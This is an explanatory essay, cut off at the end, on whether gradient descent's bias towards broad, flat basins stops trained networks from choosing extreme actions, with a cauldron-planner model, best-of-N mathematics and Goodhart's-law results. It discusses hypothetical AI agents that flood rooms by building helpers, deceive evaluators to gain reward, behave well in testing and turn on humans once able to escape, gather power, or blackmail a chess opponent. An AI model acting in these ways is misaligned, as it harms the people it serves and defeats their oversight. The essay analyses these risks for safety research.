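# Can a network with ordinary, broad-basin weights still search its way to extreme actions?

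## Why do some people think gradient descent will not reach extreme solutions?

Most leading AI systems today are neural networks, mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A training procedure called gradient descent finds these numbers. Many older warnings about advanced AI describe a machine that meets its goal in some bizarre and destructive way. Some AI safety researchers answer that gradient descent will not produce such a machine, because bizarre solutions are rare and brittle, while gradient descent settles in the broad regions where ordinary solutions lie. Others reply that a network with ordinary weights could still run a search after training, and that this search could find the bizarre action.

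### Loss, basins and flatness

Training needs a score. The training loss is a single number for how badly the network does on its training examples, so lower is better. For a network that predicts the next word of a text, the loss is high when the network gave the actual next word a low probability. Developers start from random weights and then, as Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, describes the process, update them again and again to make the network perform better, often by gradient descent. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A step of gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its slope:

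new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss

The learning rate is a small number that sets the length of the step.

Each point in weight space is one complete setting of a network's parameters. If a network had only two weights, its weight space would be a flat map, with one weight giving the east–west position and the other the north–south position. Giving each point a height equal to its loss turns the map into a landscape, and training is a walk downhill. The same idea applies to a real network, whose weight space has billions of dimensions, one for each weight.

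A basin is a connected region of weight space in which the loss stays close to its minimum. A broad basin, or flat minimum, is a large region of this kind, so the weights can change a lot before the loss rises much. In a sharp minimum, a small change in almost any direction makes the network perform much worse.

Broad basins can be enormously larger than sharp ones. Near the bottom of a basin, moving a distance *d* in some direction typically raises the loss by about ½λ*d*², where λ is the curvature in that direction. The loss therefore stays within ε of its minimum out to a distance of √(2ε/λ), so quadrupling the curvature halves that distance. The basin's volume, meaning how much of weight space it takes up, depends on the product of these distances over all directions. If one basin is half as wide as another in each of 1,000 directions, its volume is smaller by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about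 10³⁰¹, and modern networks have far more than 1,000 directions.

A common explanation for why some solutions have broader basins than others is that they are simpler. If a network can do its task using only a few of its weights, the remaining weights can take almost any value without harming performance, and each of them adds a flat direction. A solution that works only if thousands of weights have exactly the right values has a narrower basin. On this account, gradient descent is biased towards simple functions because they fill most of the low-loss part of weight space.

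### What an extreme solution would be

The opposing worry is called edge instantiation. In the 2016 wiki article *Edge instantiation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky hypothesizes that for most goals people might write down or teach to a machine, the highest-scoring outcome will lie at an edge of the space of possibilities and look to humans like a weird extreme.

Yudkowsky's first example comes from Bill Hibbard, who suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile. An AI could learn to recognise smiles from photographs, and smiles go with happiness. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough system would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. If the system has a fixed amount of matter *M* and each face uses an amount *m*, it can make *M*/*m* faces, so it makes the most faces by making *m* as small as possible. Size isn't part of the goal, but it goes to an extreme because it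 trades off against the number of faces, which the system is maximising. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that maximising some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained features to extreme values.

This claim is stronger than the familiar one that instructions are ambiguous. A machine that chose at random among all the things that count as smiles might choose something odd or something normal, but a machine that chooses the maximum systematically chooses something odd.

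The other example is the sorcerer's apprentice. Somebody tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, meaning about four buckets of water, and the agent floods the workplace. In the crudest version, the agent's score rises with the amount of water, so 4,000 buckets score higher than four. Yudkowsky then tries some fixes. If he forbids the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it builds other agents, which build further agents, which flood the workplace. If he changes the score to 1 when the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, extra water no longer adds to the score, but the agent can still raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by having copies of itself refill the cauldron repeatedly, in case one breaks down.

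Under the last repair, the agent accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999 and stops looking for better. Flooding the room also passes that test, so whether the agent does it depends on how it came up with its candidate plans. Yudkowsky points out that a single stage of its thinking that ranks options by some score may be enough to lead to the flood. In his example, a plan-suggesting routine tries to minimise its own use of disk space and happens to propose the flood first.

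These are thought experiments about advanced agents. They rest on premises that Yudkowsky states openly, including that a capable agent need not care what its makers meant and that human values are too complicated to write down in full. Even if all the premises hold, the thought experiments still differ from any real system, because the imagined agent picks the best option from the whole range of possibilities, which gradient descent does not do.

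### The reachability argument

That gap is where the critics come in. Their reasoning appears mostly in scattered remarks and forum discussions, but its steps are easy to number:

1. Extreme solutions are rare and fragile. They take up a tiny part of weight space, and a small change to the weights turns them into something else.
2. Gradient descent moves locally, by small downhill steps, and ends in large regions of low loss.
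3. So gradient descent will not end at extreme solutions, even where they would score better than ordinary ones.

The reachability argument holds that gradient descent will never reach the extreme solutions, even if they have the lowest training loss.

The premise about gradient descent combines a claim about volume with a claim about the path, and either can be true without the other. The first is that most of the weight settings that do well in training lie in broad basins. This would be just as true and relevant for somebody who drew settings at random and kept the first good one. The second is that downhill steps from a typical starting point lead towards some regions and away from others, which depends on the slopes along the whole route. A narrow pit at the bottom of a wide funnel takes up almost no volume, yet a ball dropped anywhere in the funnel rolls into it. A solution's rarity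 therefore doesn't make it unreachable unless the slopes around it also fail to lead there.

There are hints from practice that optimisation sometimes ends up in narrow regions. Developers often stop training early because, after some point, more training makes the network worse on new examples. In a comment on David Manheim's *What does Optimization Mean, Again?* (2019), John Maxwell speculated that this happens because long optimisation is liable to end on a "tall and narrow peak" that generalises poorly (here, higher points are better, so a peak corresponds to a basin). Manheim had warned against reading too much into the length of a search, since a long search may only be an inefficient one.

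It is also hard to generalize about the path because it depends on details that developers choose. Sohl-Dickstein mapped which hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) make training succeed or fail, and found that the boundary between them is a fractal. Near that boundary, a minute change in a setting can decide whether a run works. This finding is about whether training succeeds, not which solution a successful run reaches, but it gives some reason to be wary of simple pictures of a ball rolling into the nearest big valley.

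### Garrabrant's question and the two rockets

An early discussion began when Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, asked how gradient descent interacts with Goodhart's law, some time before Manheim's post of July 2019. The law concerns proxies, the measurable stand-ins that people optimise when they cannot measure what they want. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) state the law as a prediction that optimising an imperfect proxy beyond some critical point lowers performance on the true objective, and they observed this in many of their test environments.

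Garrabrant questioned a convenient way people model optimisation, which is to draw 2ⁿ options at random, keep the one with the highest score, and call this *n* bits of optimisation. He suspected that gradient descent behaves differently, and gave an example with two ways of designing a rocket.

Garrabrant compared two ways of designing rockets with an AI system. In procedure A, the system optimises designs against specifications that people wrote down, and a human looks through the results until one seems acceptable. In procedure B, the system also optimises the design for the approval of an accurate model of the human. Garrabrant found B more worrying. He suspected that human approval is a decent guide to real value when somebody samples designs, even a great many of them, but a bad guide when a local search has shaped the designs to win approval. Adversarial examples, the slightly altered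 inputs that fool image classifiers, added to his concern. His intuition ran against the reachability argument, because he expected local search to be the method that finds the weird solutions.

One respondent in the thread took the opposite view, using a simple version of the reachability argument. They argued that working rockets are probably surrounded by broad basins of almost-working rockets, from which local search can reach them. A rocket whose design spells out a message to persuade the experimenter to approve it is much more fragile, because a small change would destroy the message. Local search should therefore tend to find real rockets.

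The answer used rainfall to show that how often a search reaches a place depends on the slopes leading there as well as the place's size. If rain fell at random on the United States and ran downhill, far more of it would end up at the mouth of the Mississippi than in Death Valley, although Death Valley is below sea level. This is because the Mississippi drains a large part of the continent, while few slopes lead into Death Valley. Picking points on the map at random would hit equal areas of the two places equally often. The answer said that the shape of the slopes might likewise favour almost-working rockets, even if convincing messages were more common.

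Another participant agreed with Garrabrant that local search was the more dangerous method, but for the simpler reason that it is much stronger. Image classifiers have millions of parameters, and their success suggests that gradient descent supplies somewhere between thousands and trillions of bits of optimisation. Matching even a thousand bits by sampling would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ draws. A sampler will stop at a design that only just wins approval, while local search will carry on to one that wins far more. If so, comparing the two methods at the same level of approval leaves out much of the danger.

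Another commenter thought that whether gradient descent finds worse solutions than other methods is a fuzzy property of the particular problem, and that one can design problems either way. In some, most solutions are safe but climbing from them leads to unsafe ones with higher scores, while in others the opposite holds. The commenter added that this assumes "no inner optimizers appear". An inner optimizer is a trained model that itself runs a search, which *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) calls a mesa-optimizer. If training produces one, knowing which regions gradient descent favours is no longer enough to tell whether extreme solutions will be found, because the model's own search matters too.

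### A small experiment

Garrabrant had also proposed a test of two ways to choose points, given a true function *V* and a proxy *U*. One way picks points at random, and the other starts at random points and climbs *U*. The test compares only points with the same proxy score, to see which group has the higher true value. Without this restriction, the comparison would mostly show that climbing produces higher proxy scores.

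Evan Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen ran a version of it at a workshop. Their true utility function was a small neural network, with three hidden layers of ten neurons each, that turned ten numbers between 0 and 1 into a score. They first trained it on 1,023 random data points, because freshly initialised networks were so smooth and so alike that the proxy learned them too easily. The proxy was a second network of the same design, fitted to the true function at only 50 points. That is very few for ten dimensions, where a cube has 1,024 corners. Then they drew a million random points, moved each one by 50 gradient steps on the proxy, and sorted all the points into narrow bands by proxy score. They repeated this ten times and averaged the results.

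Among points with equal proxy scores, those reached by climbing were fairly consistently worse on the true utility than the random points, as Garrabrant had feared.

The result reversed when Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen fitted the proxy by matching its gradient, instead of its values, to the true function's at the sampled points. The climbed points now did significantly better than the random ones. This is probably because a climber uses only slopes. A proxy can have the right values at 50 points but slope the wrong way between them, and a climber then follows those wrong slopes.

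Some algebra from Maxwell fits this reading. He wrote the proxy as the true value plus an error, *U* = *V* + *W*. If the slopes of the error are unrelated to the slopes of the true value, then the covariance between the slope of *U* and the slope of *V* equals the variance of the slope of *V*, which is never negative. So, on average, climbing the proxy also climbs the true value. But he added that a learned proxy probably makes larger errors on inputs unlike its training data, so the highest scores may come mainly from error.

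The experiment's networks are tiny, and several people in the thread doubted that random functions are a good model of real goals, where a proxy usually goes wrong because somebody misunderstood the causes at work. Manheim tried something similar with random polynomials and could not draw any useful conclusions from it. Still, changing how the proxy was fitted reversed the experiment's result, which makes it hard to maintain that local search is inherently safe or inherently unsafe.

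A low level of optimisation would not guarantee safety either. In the cup-filling example from Manheim's post, overfilling the cup so that water spills everywhere is a failure at an extreme. But a system might also break the cup by moving it up against a wall to catch more water, which takes very little optimisation. Even a sound argument that gradient descent never reaches extremes would not rule out accidents of that sort.

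### Does it matter that gradient descent falls short?

Alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Alex Turner later debated what it would mean for safety if gradient descent misses the best solutions. Turner had argued in an essay that a system trained by reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for what it does, won't necessarily end up aiming at reward.

Christiano conceded that gradient descent will not find optimal policies (a policy is a system's rule for choosing actions), and that a safety strategy might try to exploit this, but he did not see why it changed the conclusion. He argued that once a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to outperform a policy of simply trying to do the task, so he expected gradient descent to select it over time. In his view, if model A gets a lower loss than model B, that is a strong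 reason to expect A, even if the shape of the loss landscape may complicate the search. He also asked why the same doubts would not have ruled out existing results such as the language model GPT-3, which presumably began with mere statistical associations between words but which gradient descent turned into something that represents their meanings.

Turner answered that selecting for something does not in general produce an agent that pursues it. Evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, but humans do not spend their lives maximising it. Christiano had already said that people do have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren. Turner thought that a lower loss might be a reason to expect model A, but that it does not explain how training would produce it.

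He gave an example of how the chain could break. An agent has received a reward of 1 each time it reached a raspberry. Now it is in a maze that also contains a blueberry worth 100. In reinforcement learning of this kind, the agent learns only from what it does. If it never goes to the blueberry, no update pushes it towards blueberries, however large the reward. A reflective agent might stay away deliberately, because it could foresee that eating the blueberry would change what it wants and lead to fewer raspberries later.

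Another participant was unconvinced, arguing that an agent able to predict how training will change it can also predict the reward, and will pursue it. This participant was willing to bet that EfficientZero, a reinforcement-learning system that plans with a learned model of its environment, would take the blueberry. Someone else pointed out that such an agent chooses actions using a learned estimate of value, which can differ from the reward. Nobody in the exchange reported running the maze experiment.

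Turner's example is an argument about the path training takes. Even if the blueberry-seeking policy had a vast basin, the agent would still not reach it, because its own behaviour keeps the relevant experience out of its training data. The reflective version of the example also assumes an agent that already models the future and chooses among possible courses of action, which is the kind of agent the reachability argument was supposed to make unlikely.

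Ajeya Cotra made a point similar to Christiano's in the *Appendices* to her essay on the Cold Takes blog. She expects a powerful model to learn to do whatever gets the most reward, including deceiving its evaluators, and she thinks anyone who expects otherwise is claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent is "consistently suboptimal". She would be persuaded if researchers showed that a model had some capability, chose training that ought to encourage its use, and correctly predicted that the model would do some other specific thing because that is more natural for gradient descent. They would have to do this many times in different domains. For example, they might show that a model can recognise the colour red, reward it whenever it approaches a red object, and correctly predict that it will approach purple objects instead.

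This standard is strict, perhaps too strict, because a person can know that gradient descent is unlikely to find a particular solution without being able to say which one it will find. But Cotra is right that it isn't enough to show that gradient descent is generally imperfect. It misses countless solutions, which is reassuring only if the dangerous ones are among them.

### Extreme in which space?

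The word "solution" also means different things in these arguments. The broad basins in the rocket answer are in a space of rocket designs. In Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen's experiment, the climbers move through the inputs of a network whose weights stay fixed. The reachability argument is about weights, while a flooded workplace is an outcome in the world.

Weight extremity is how unusual or finely tuned a network's parameters are. Outcome extremity is how unusual the resulting action or state of the world is. Gradient descent plausibly avoids weights that work only if thousands of them are exactly right. But concluding from this that the workplace is safe requires assuming that extreme outcomes require extreme weights, and the numbered argument doesn't include that premise. After training, the weights stay fixed and the network starts choosing actions. If it generates many plans and picks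 the one with the highest score, the small steps that shaped its weights no longer limit which plan it picks. Anyone reassured by broad basins therefore has to specify whether they expect extremes to be missing from the space of weights or the space of outcomes.

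## How can ordinary weights produce an extreme action?

A trained network can choose an extreme action if its weights implement a search over plans. The result depends on the available plans as well as the weights.

Let θ (theta) stand for the complete list of weights that training settles on. Run time is the period when these weights are fixed and the model is choosing actions. In a situation *x*, the model has a set of available plans, and it gives each plan *a* a score V_θ(*x*, *a*). The subscript shows that the score depends on the weights. The model then carries out the plan with the highest score:

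chosen plan = the *a*, among all plans available in *x*, that makes V_θ(*x*, *a*) largest

The evaluator is whatever in the model produces the scores, and the planner is the part that carries out the whole search. A learned search is one that arose in training without anyone programming it.

Edge instantiation is a property of the action *a* that a network selects, whereas basin volume describes the network's weights θ. A few lines of code can return the largest number in a list, and those lines are the same whether that number is 7 or 7 million. Inspecting the code would reveal nothing odd, because the extreme number comes from the list. Similarly, a planner's weights can be unremarkable even when the plan they select is bizarre.

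### A search inside the trained network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. Gradient descent fits this definition because it searches through weight settings for a low loss, and so does a planning algorithm. If gradient descent produces a network that runs a planning algorithm, gradient descent is the base optimizer and the network is a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". Training selects weights using the base objective, such as the loss, while the network selects plans using its mesa-objective, which no programmer wrote.

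A mesa-optimizer is defined by its internal structure rather than its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well without searching for anything. Similarly, a network that adds four buckets of water to a cauldron out of trained habit isn't a mesa-optimizer, even if four buckets is the best choice. An observer might be unable to tell it from a planner until a new option appeared. The habitual network would keep adding four buckets, while the planner would compare the new option with the old ones.

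Once training ends, the base objective no longer affects what the model does. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and training would reward both equally. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to look for red things would navigate competently to the red objects instead of the doors.

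They also warn that the safety properties of a base optimizer may not transfer to a mesa-optimizer, which could take "extremal actions" that its developers never intended. One such property is that gradient descent moves in small steps and tends to end in broad regions. A planner doesn't have to move in small steps. It can go from "add four buckets" to "build a fleet of helpers" by comparing the two directly, without passing through any plans in between.

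As Yudkowsky argued with his disk-space example, one stage that ranks options anywhere in the agent's thinking is enough to produce an extreme action, even if the planner as a whole is not a maximiser. He adds that a system that accepts any good-enough plan might build a second system that maximises, because building it could be a good-enough plan.

Yudkowsky also describes a "context change problem", in which an agent behaves normally while it has only normal options, then chooses extreme ones when they become available, even though its goal hasn't changed. A small version of the cauldron story shows how this could happen to a model with ordinary weights.

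### A cauldron and three weights

Suppose the evaluator has just three weights:

score = w₁ × (chance of a full cauldron) − w₂ × effort − w₃ × (buckets spilled)

The planner scores each available plan and picks the one with the highest score. During training it has three plans to choose from, and it does well if it adds four buckets. At deployment, a fourth plan becomes available, in which the model sets helpers to work and they flood the room.

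| Plan | Chance of a full cauldron | Effort | Buckets spilled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add two buckets | 0.50 | 2 | 0 | 0.50w₁ − 2w₂ |
| Add four buckets | 0.99 | 4 | 0 | 0.99w₁ − 4w₂ |
| Flood the room with helpers (deployment only) | 0.9999 | 3 | 400 | 0.9999w₁ − 3w₂ − 400w₃ |

If w₁ and w₂ are positive, four buckets beats doing nothing when 0.99w₁ > 4w₂, that is, when w₁/w₂ is above about 4.04. Four buckets beats two when 0.49w₁ > 2w₂, that is, when w₁/w₂ is above about 4.08. Every positive pair with a ratio above about 4.08 therefore leads to the choice of four buckets and perfect performance in training.

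This region of weights is broad. At w₁ = 100 and w₂ = 1, the model would still add four buckets if w₁ were cut by 95% or w₂ were multiplied by 24. Gradient descent would be very unlikely to miss the region, and the weights inside it are not finely tuned.

If the flood is added as an option and w₃ is zero, the flood scores higher than four buckets by 0.0099w₁ + w₂, because it is more likely to fill the cauldron and takes less effort. This difference is positive for every pair in the region, so all of these models, which were perfect in training, now flood the room with their weights unchanged.

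This training doesn't determine whether w₃ is zero. None of the training plans spills any water, so w₃ always multiplies zero, and changing it has no effect on the loss. w₃ is therefore one of the flat directions that make a basin broad, so the same basin contains models that flood the room and models that don't, depending on their value of w₃.

A very small penalty on spills, w₃, is enough to put the weights in the safe part of the basin. At w₁ = 100 and w₂ = 1, four buckets scores 95 and the flood scores 96.99 − 400w₃, so any w₃ above about 0.005 prevents the flood. At that value, it would take 20,000 spilled buckets to cancel out the value of a full cauldron. A model that had also learned to mop floors, or had read a lot of text by people who mind water damage, would probably have a w₃ far above 0.005.

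But if the network trains only on the cauldron task, nothing pushes w₃ up. If w₃ started at a random value between −1 and 1 and stayed there, just over half of the possible values would lead to a flood. Many training procedures also shrink each weight slightly at every step unless the loss counteracts this, which would bring an unused w₃ close to zero.

So a broad basin doesn't by itself rule out the extreme action. Whether it happens depends on what the model has learned about spills in other tasks. This gives some support to people who expect modern models to behave sensibly, because their training covers an enormous range of situations.

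The example also depends on the flood taking little effort. If it took an effort of 5 instead of 3, then with w₃ = 0 the model would choose the flood only if w₁/w₂ were above about 101. At w₁ = 100 and w₂ = 1, the flood would score 94.99, and the model would choose four buckets, which score 95. If w₁ and w₂ were drawn evenly from the same range, only about 4% of the pairs that pass training would flood the room. The original flood takes an effort of only 3 because the effort term counts the model's own work and not the work of its helpers. Without this gap in the score, which is much like the gap around spills, the whole region would not choose the flood.

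### The same weights with more candidates

The cauldron model starts with a short list of plans, but a planner may have to come up with its own. Suppose it generates *N* candidates at random and carries out the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-*N*. The weights are the same whether *N* is 10 or 10,000.

Suppose also that one candidate in 1,000 is the flood. The chance that the flood appears at least once among N candidates is 1 − 0.999ᴺ, which is about 1% for 10 candidates, 10% for 100 and 99.995% for 10,000. A model with w₃ = 0 picks the flood whenever it appears. The same weights can therefore flood the room in about 1% of attempts or in nearly all of them, depending on N, which an operator can change after training.

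The best score tends to rise as the number of candidate plans grows. Suppose the scores follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. The best of 10 candidates then has an expected score of about 1.54, the best of 100 about 2.51 and the best of 10,000 about 3.85. The values for 10 and 100 are half the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores, which *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) lists as 3.078 and 5.015. For 10,000, the formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives 3.86. For any other bell curve, the expected best score is the average plus the matching figure times the standard deviation. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) uses this rule to estimate the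 best score that a given number of samples will reach.

The expected best score grows slowly with the number of candidates, *N*. According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, it is never more than √(2 ln *N*), and even with ten billion candidates it is only about 6.45. Plans become rare much faster than their scores rise. For example, only about one plan in 17,000 scores above 3.85.

Blind sampling is also a weak kind of search. By the measure Garrabrant questioned, 10,000 draws amount to only about 13 bits of optimisation. A planner that improves its promising candidates step by step could achieve much more. Researchers have to measure how much today's models gain from searching longer.

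Real scores don't follow the bell curve exactly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compares the curve with the scores of 8,192 answers to each of four prompts and finds systematic departures, particularly at the extremes, where a search for the best plan ends up.

### When part of the score is error

A higher score indicates a better action only if the evaluator is right. To see when it is right, we can split the score into true value and error, as Maxwell did with his proxy.

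True value here means how good the plan really is by the standards of the people the model works for. In the simplest case, value and error are independent (knowing one tells you nothing about the other) and both follow bell curves. If their standard deviations are *s* and *e*, then on average a fraction *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²) of a high score is true value and the rest is error. The scores have a standard deviation of √(*s*² + *e*²), so the expected true value of the chosen plan is:

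(expected best of *N*) × *s*² / √(*s*² + *e*²)

The table sets *s* to 1 and compares a mediocre evaluator (*e* = 1) with a very bad one (*e* = 3).

| Candidates | Expected best of *N* standard normal scores | True value of chosen plan, *e* = 1 | True value of chosen plan, *e* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 1.22 |
| 10 billion | 6.45 | 4.56 | 2.04 |

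Searching longer finds better plans even with the very bad evaluator, where nine tenths of the winning score is error. An imperfect evaluator alone therefore doesn't make extreme search harmful. The harm also depends on how often the evaluator makes enormous errors.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a level *x* falls more slowly than any exponential curve as *x* grows. The bell curve is light-tailed because this chance falls extremely fast. If a plan's score of 10 is the sum of its true value and an error, and both follow the same bell curve, the most likely split is 5 of each, because two fairly large numbers are much more likely than one very large one. If value still follows the bell curve but errors follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*³, the most likely split is a true value of only about 0.4 and an error of 9.6.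 For a score of 100, the most likely true value is about 0.04.

With these heavy-tailed errors, the largest error among *N* plans is typically around the cube root of *N*, which is 2.2 for 10 plans, 4.6 for 100 and 21.5 for 10,000. The best true value among 10,000 plans is only about 3.85. Best-of-*N* search therefore picks plans that are somewhat better than average when there are few candidates, but with very many it mostly picks whichever plan has the largest error, and the benefit of searching disappears.

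Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They considered plans whose score exceeds some threshold and let the threshold rise without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of the true value, which has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value of these plans falls back to the average for all plans. "Catastrophic" here means that selection loses all its benefit, not that the plans are worse than average. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and independent of a true value with no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

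Filling a cauldron has an upper limit, because it can't be more than full. *Whether or Where?* (2026) covers a task that either succeeds or fails, with errors that follow a bell curve. As the number of candidates grows, the chance that the chosen answer succeeds approaches 100%.

Kwa and colleagues also checked two reward models, networks that imitate human ratings of a language model's answers. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked light-tailed. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify. A deliberate search for high-scoring strings found only modest scores, but it covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings. These results are mildly reassuring about two fairly small evaluators from a few years ago, but they provide little evidence about evaluators that might arise inside a planner.

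The assumption of independence is the bigger weakness. Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate it, and they give an example of what can happen when it fails. True values follow a bell curve, and the errors average zero at every level of true value. Only plans with a true value between −1 and 1 have errors, which follow a wider bell curve. Nothing in the example is heavy-tailed, yet nearly all the highest-scoring plans are mediocre ones with large positive errors.

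The errors can also be largest for the worst plans. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out what happens when value and error both follow bell curves but may be related. If value has variance *a* (the square of its standard deviation), error has variance *b*, and *c* is their covariance, a measure of how far they rise and fall together, the share of a high score that is true value is:

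(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

The assumption that value varies more than error keeps this share positive. Without it, the share can be negative. For example, with *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the share is −0.25, so each additional point of score goes with a quarter of a point less true value. Searching harder then lowers true value, even though all the tails are light.

In the cauldron example, suppose each spilled bucket lowers a plan's true value by 0.5 points, but the model has w₃ = 0. At w₁ = 100 and w₂ = 1, the flood scores 96.99, but its true value is 96.99 − 200, or about −103. The error is 200 for the flood and zero for every other plan. It is largest for the worst plan because the evaluator leaves out the damage that makes that plan bad, so the theorems about independent, light-tailed errors don't apply.

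El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising a measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, where it harms that goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a heavy-tailed example of the strong kind, in which low true values tend to come with large errors. In one version, doubling the required score cuts the expected true value to a quarter.

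The same mathematics applies to training. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) treat training as selection from a distribution over weights, and argue that enough of it will eventually favour models whose measured performance diverges from what their developers want. They say nobody can tell in advance when this will happen, and recommend limiting optimisation, for example by stopping training early. Some of their case is speculative, since it assumes that the unfavourable kind of error is a plausible default for general-purpose systems, and the theorems behind it cover only particular distributions. Stopping early would also limit only the selection of weights, not the number of plans the finished model compares.

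### What has to be true for this to happen

The central argument needs four premises, and an extreme outcome is likely only if they hold together:

1. **The model contains a planner.** It has to compare plans at run time, as opposed to repeating habits that worked in training. The argument shows what a planner with ordinary weights could do, and it leaves open whether ordinary training builds one.
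2. **The planner considers a wide set of plans.** If the flood never comes up as a candidate, the model can't choose it, whatever its weights are.
3. **The evaluator errs at the extremes.** It has to give a high score to some extreme plan that people would hate. Random inaccuracy isn't enough, as the bell-curve figures show.
4. **The model is competent enough to carry the plan out.** The 0.9999 in the cauldron table is the model's own estimate. If it can't actually build working helpers, the result may be some broken machinery and an empty cauldron.

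The argument relies on all four premises being true. If they were independent and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 6%. At 90% each, it would be about 66%. But the premises are probably not independent, because a more capable model is likely to plan more, think of more options and carry them out better.

Greater capability should also correct the evaluator to some extent, since a capable model will make fewer mistakes about what its plans lead to. But better predictions wouldn't change the flooding model's w₃. The model already predicts correctly that 400 buckets will end up on the floor, and then multiplies 400 by w₃, which is zero.

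Developers could try to fix the evaluator directly by making w₃ positive, which solves this particular problem but covers only spills. Another plan might fill the cauldron by emptying the town's reservoir. In 2016, Yudkowsky saw three main possible solutions: an evaluator that covers everything people care about, a system that doesn't push to extremes at any stage of its thinking, or a general penalty for large effects on the world. He considered the second and third open problems at the time. The first is demanding because it requires the right weight for every kind of damage a plan could do.

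### Are powerful plans dangerous whoever finds them?

Some people hold the stronger view that the danger lies in the plans themselves, and that it hardly matters what finds them. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* presents this view through a fictionalised conversation with John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. The Wentworth character claims that, of all possible plans for curing cancer, most of those that would work involve gathering resources and power, since these help with nearly anything, and that most ways of gathering power are bad for people. Human values are complicated, so a plan is unlikely to respect them by accident.

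The argument is supposed to apply even to an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions and doesn't act on its own plans. Someone who asked the oracle for a cure would receive a plan from the top of the list and carry it out themselves. Reading the plans first might not help much, because a harmful plan can be hard to recognise, and the reader might have to go through a huge number before finding one that was both effective and safe.

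One commenter replied by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks. The reasoning looks the same for beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis (an unsolved problem in mathematics), founding a billion-dollar company or taking over the galaxy. It clearly fails for chess, since chess programs beat grandmasters without seizing any power. So the argument must depend on some unstated difference between winning at chess and curing cancer. Others suggested that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. The commenter agreed that this made sense, but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty and not at half or ten times that level.

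Another participant defended the chess example by arguing that an oracle looking for the plan most likely to win might suggest asking the grandmaster about his recent trip to Madrid. The grandmaster would realise that somebody knew about his affair, and would lose on purpose. The original commenter agreed that a highly agentic system might do such things, but denied that a system must be highly agentic to play chess very well.

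The weak step in the cancer argument is inferring what a search will find from what most possible plans are like. A planner doesn't pick evenly from all possible plans. If it learned to propose plans from human writing, most of its candidates will resemble things people have already thought of doing, and only a long search or a badly wrong evaluator would take it far from them. The range of candidates also limits a chess program. As one participant pointed out, programmers can describe the whole space that such a program searches. It can examine millions of positions without ever threatening the person it is playing, because every candidate is a legal move.

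## Does flatness in weight space also restrain what the network does?

The cauldron planner chooses an extreme action even though its weights are ordinary. Some critics would answer that behaviour can't be separated from weights so easily, because the weights determine how a network responds to its inputs. In a review of papers on gradient descent, AI alignment researcher Quintin Pope gave the intuition that small changes to most parameters don't affect behaviour much, especially in a flat basin.

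Pope and Nora Belrose use a related idea in their essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They argue that neural networks favour functions whose outputs change little as their inputs change. They use this to answer the fear that an AI system will behave well during testing and turn on humans once it can escape, which would require its behaviour to change dramatically in response to subtle cues.

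### From flat weights to smooth outputs

Ma and Ying (2021) proved a version of this link in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual form of gradient descent, which estimates the slopes at each step from a small random batch of training examples.

The proof starts from the fact that a network's first layer multiplies the inputs by weights. In the smallest case there is one input *x* and one first-layer weight *w*. The rest of the network receives only the product *wx*, so making *w* 1% larger has exactly the same effect on the output as making *x* 1% larger. For an output *f*, this means:

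slope of *f* in *x* = (*w*/*x*) × slope of *f* in *w*

If the output barely responds to *w*, it barely responds to *x* either, unless *w* is very large or *x* is very small.

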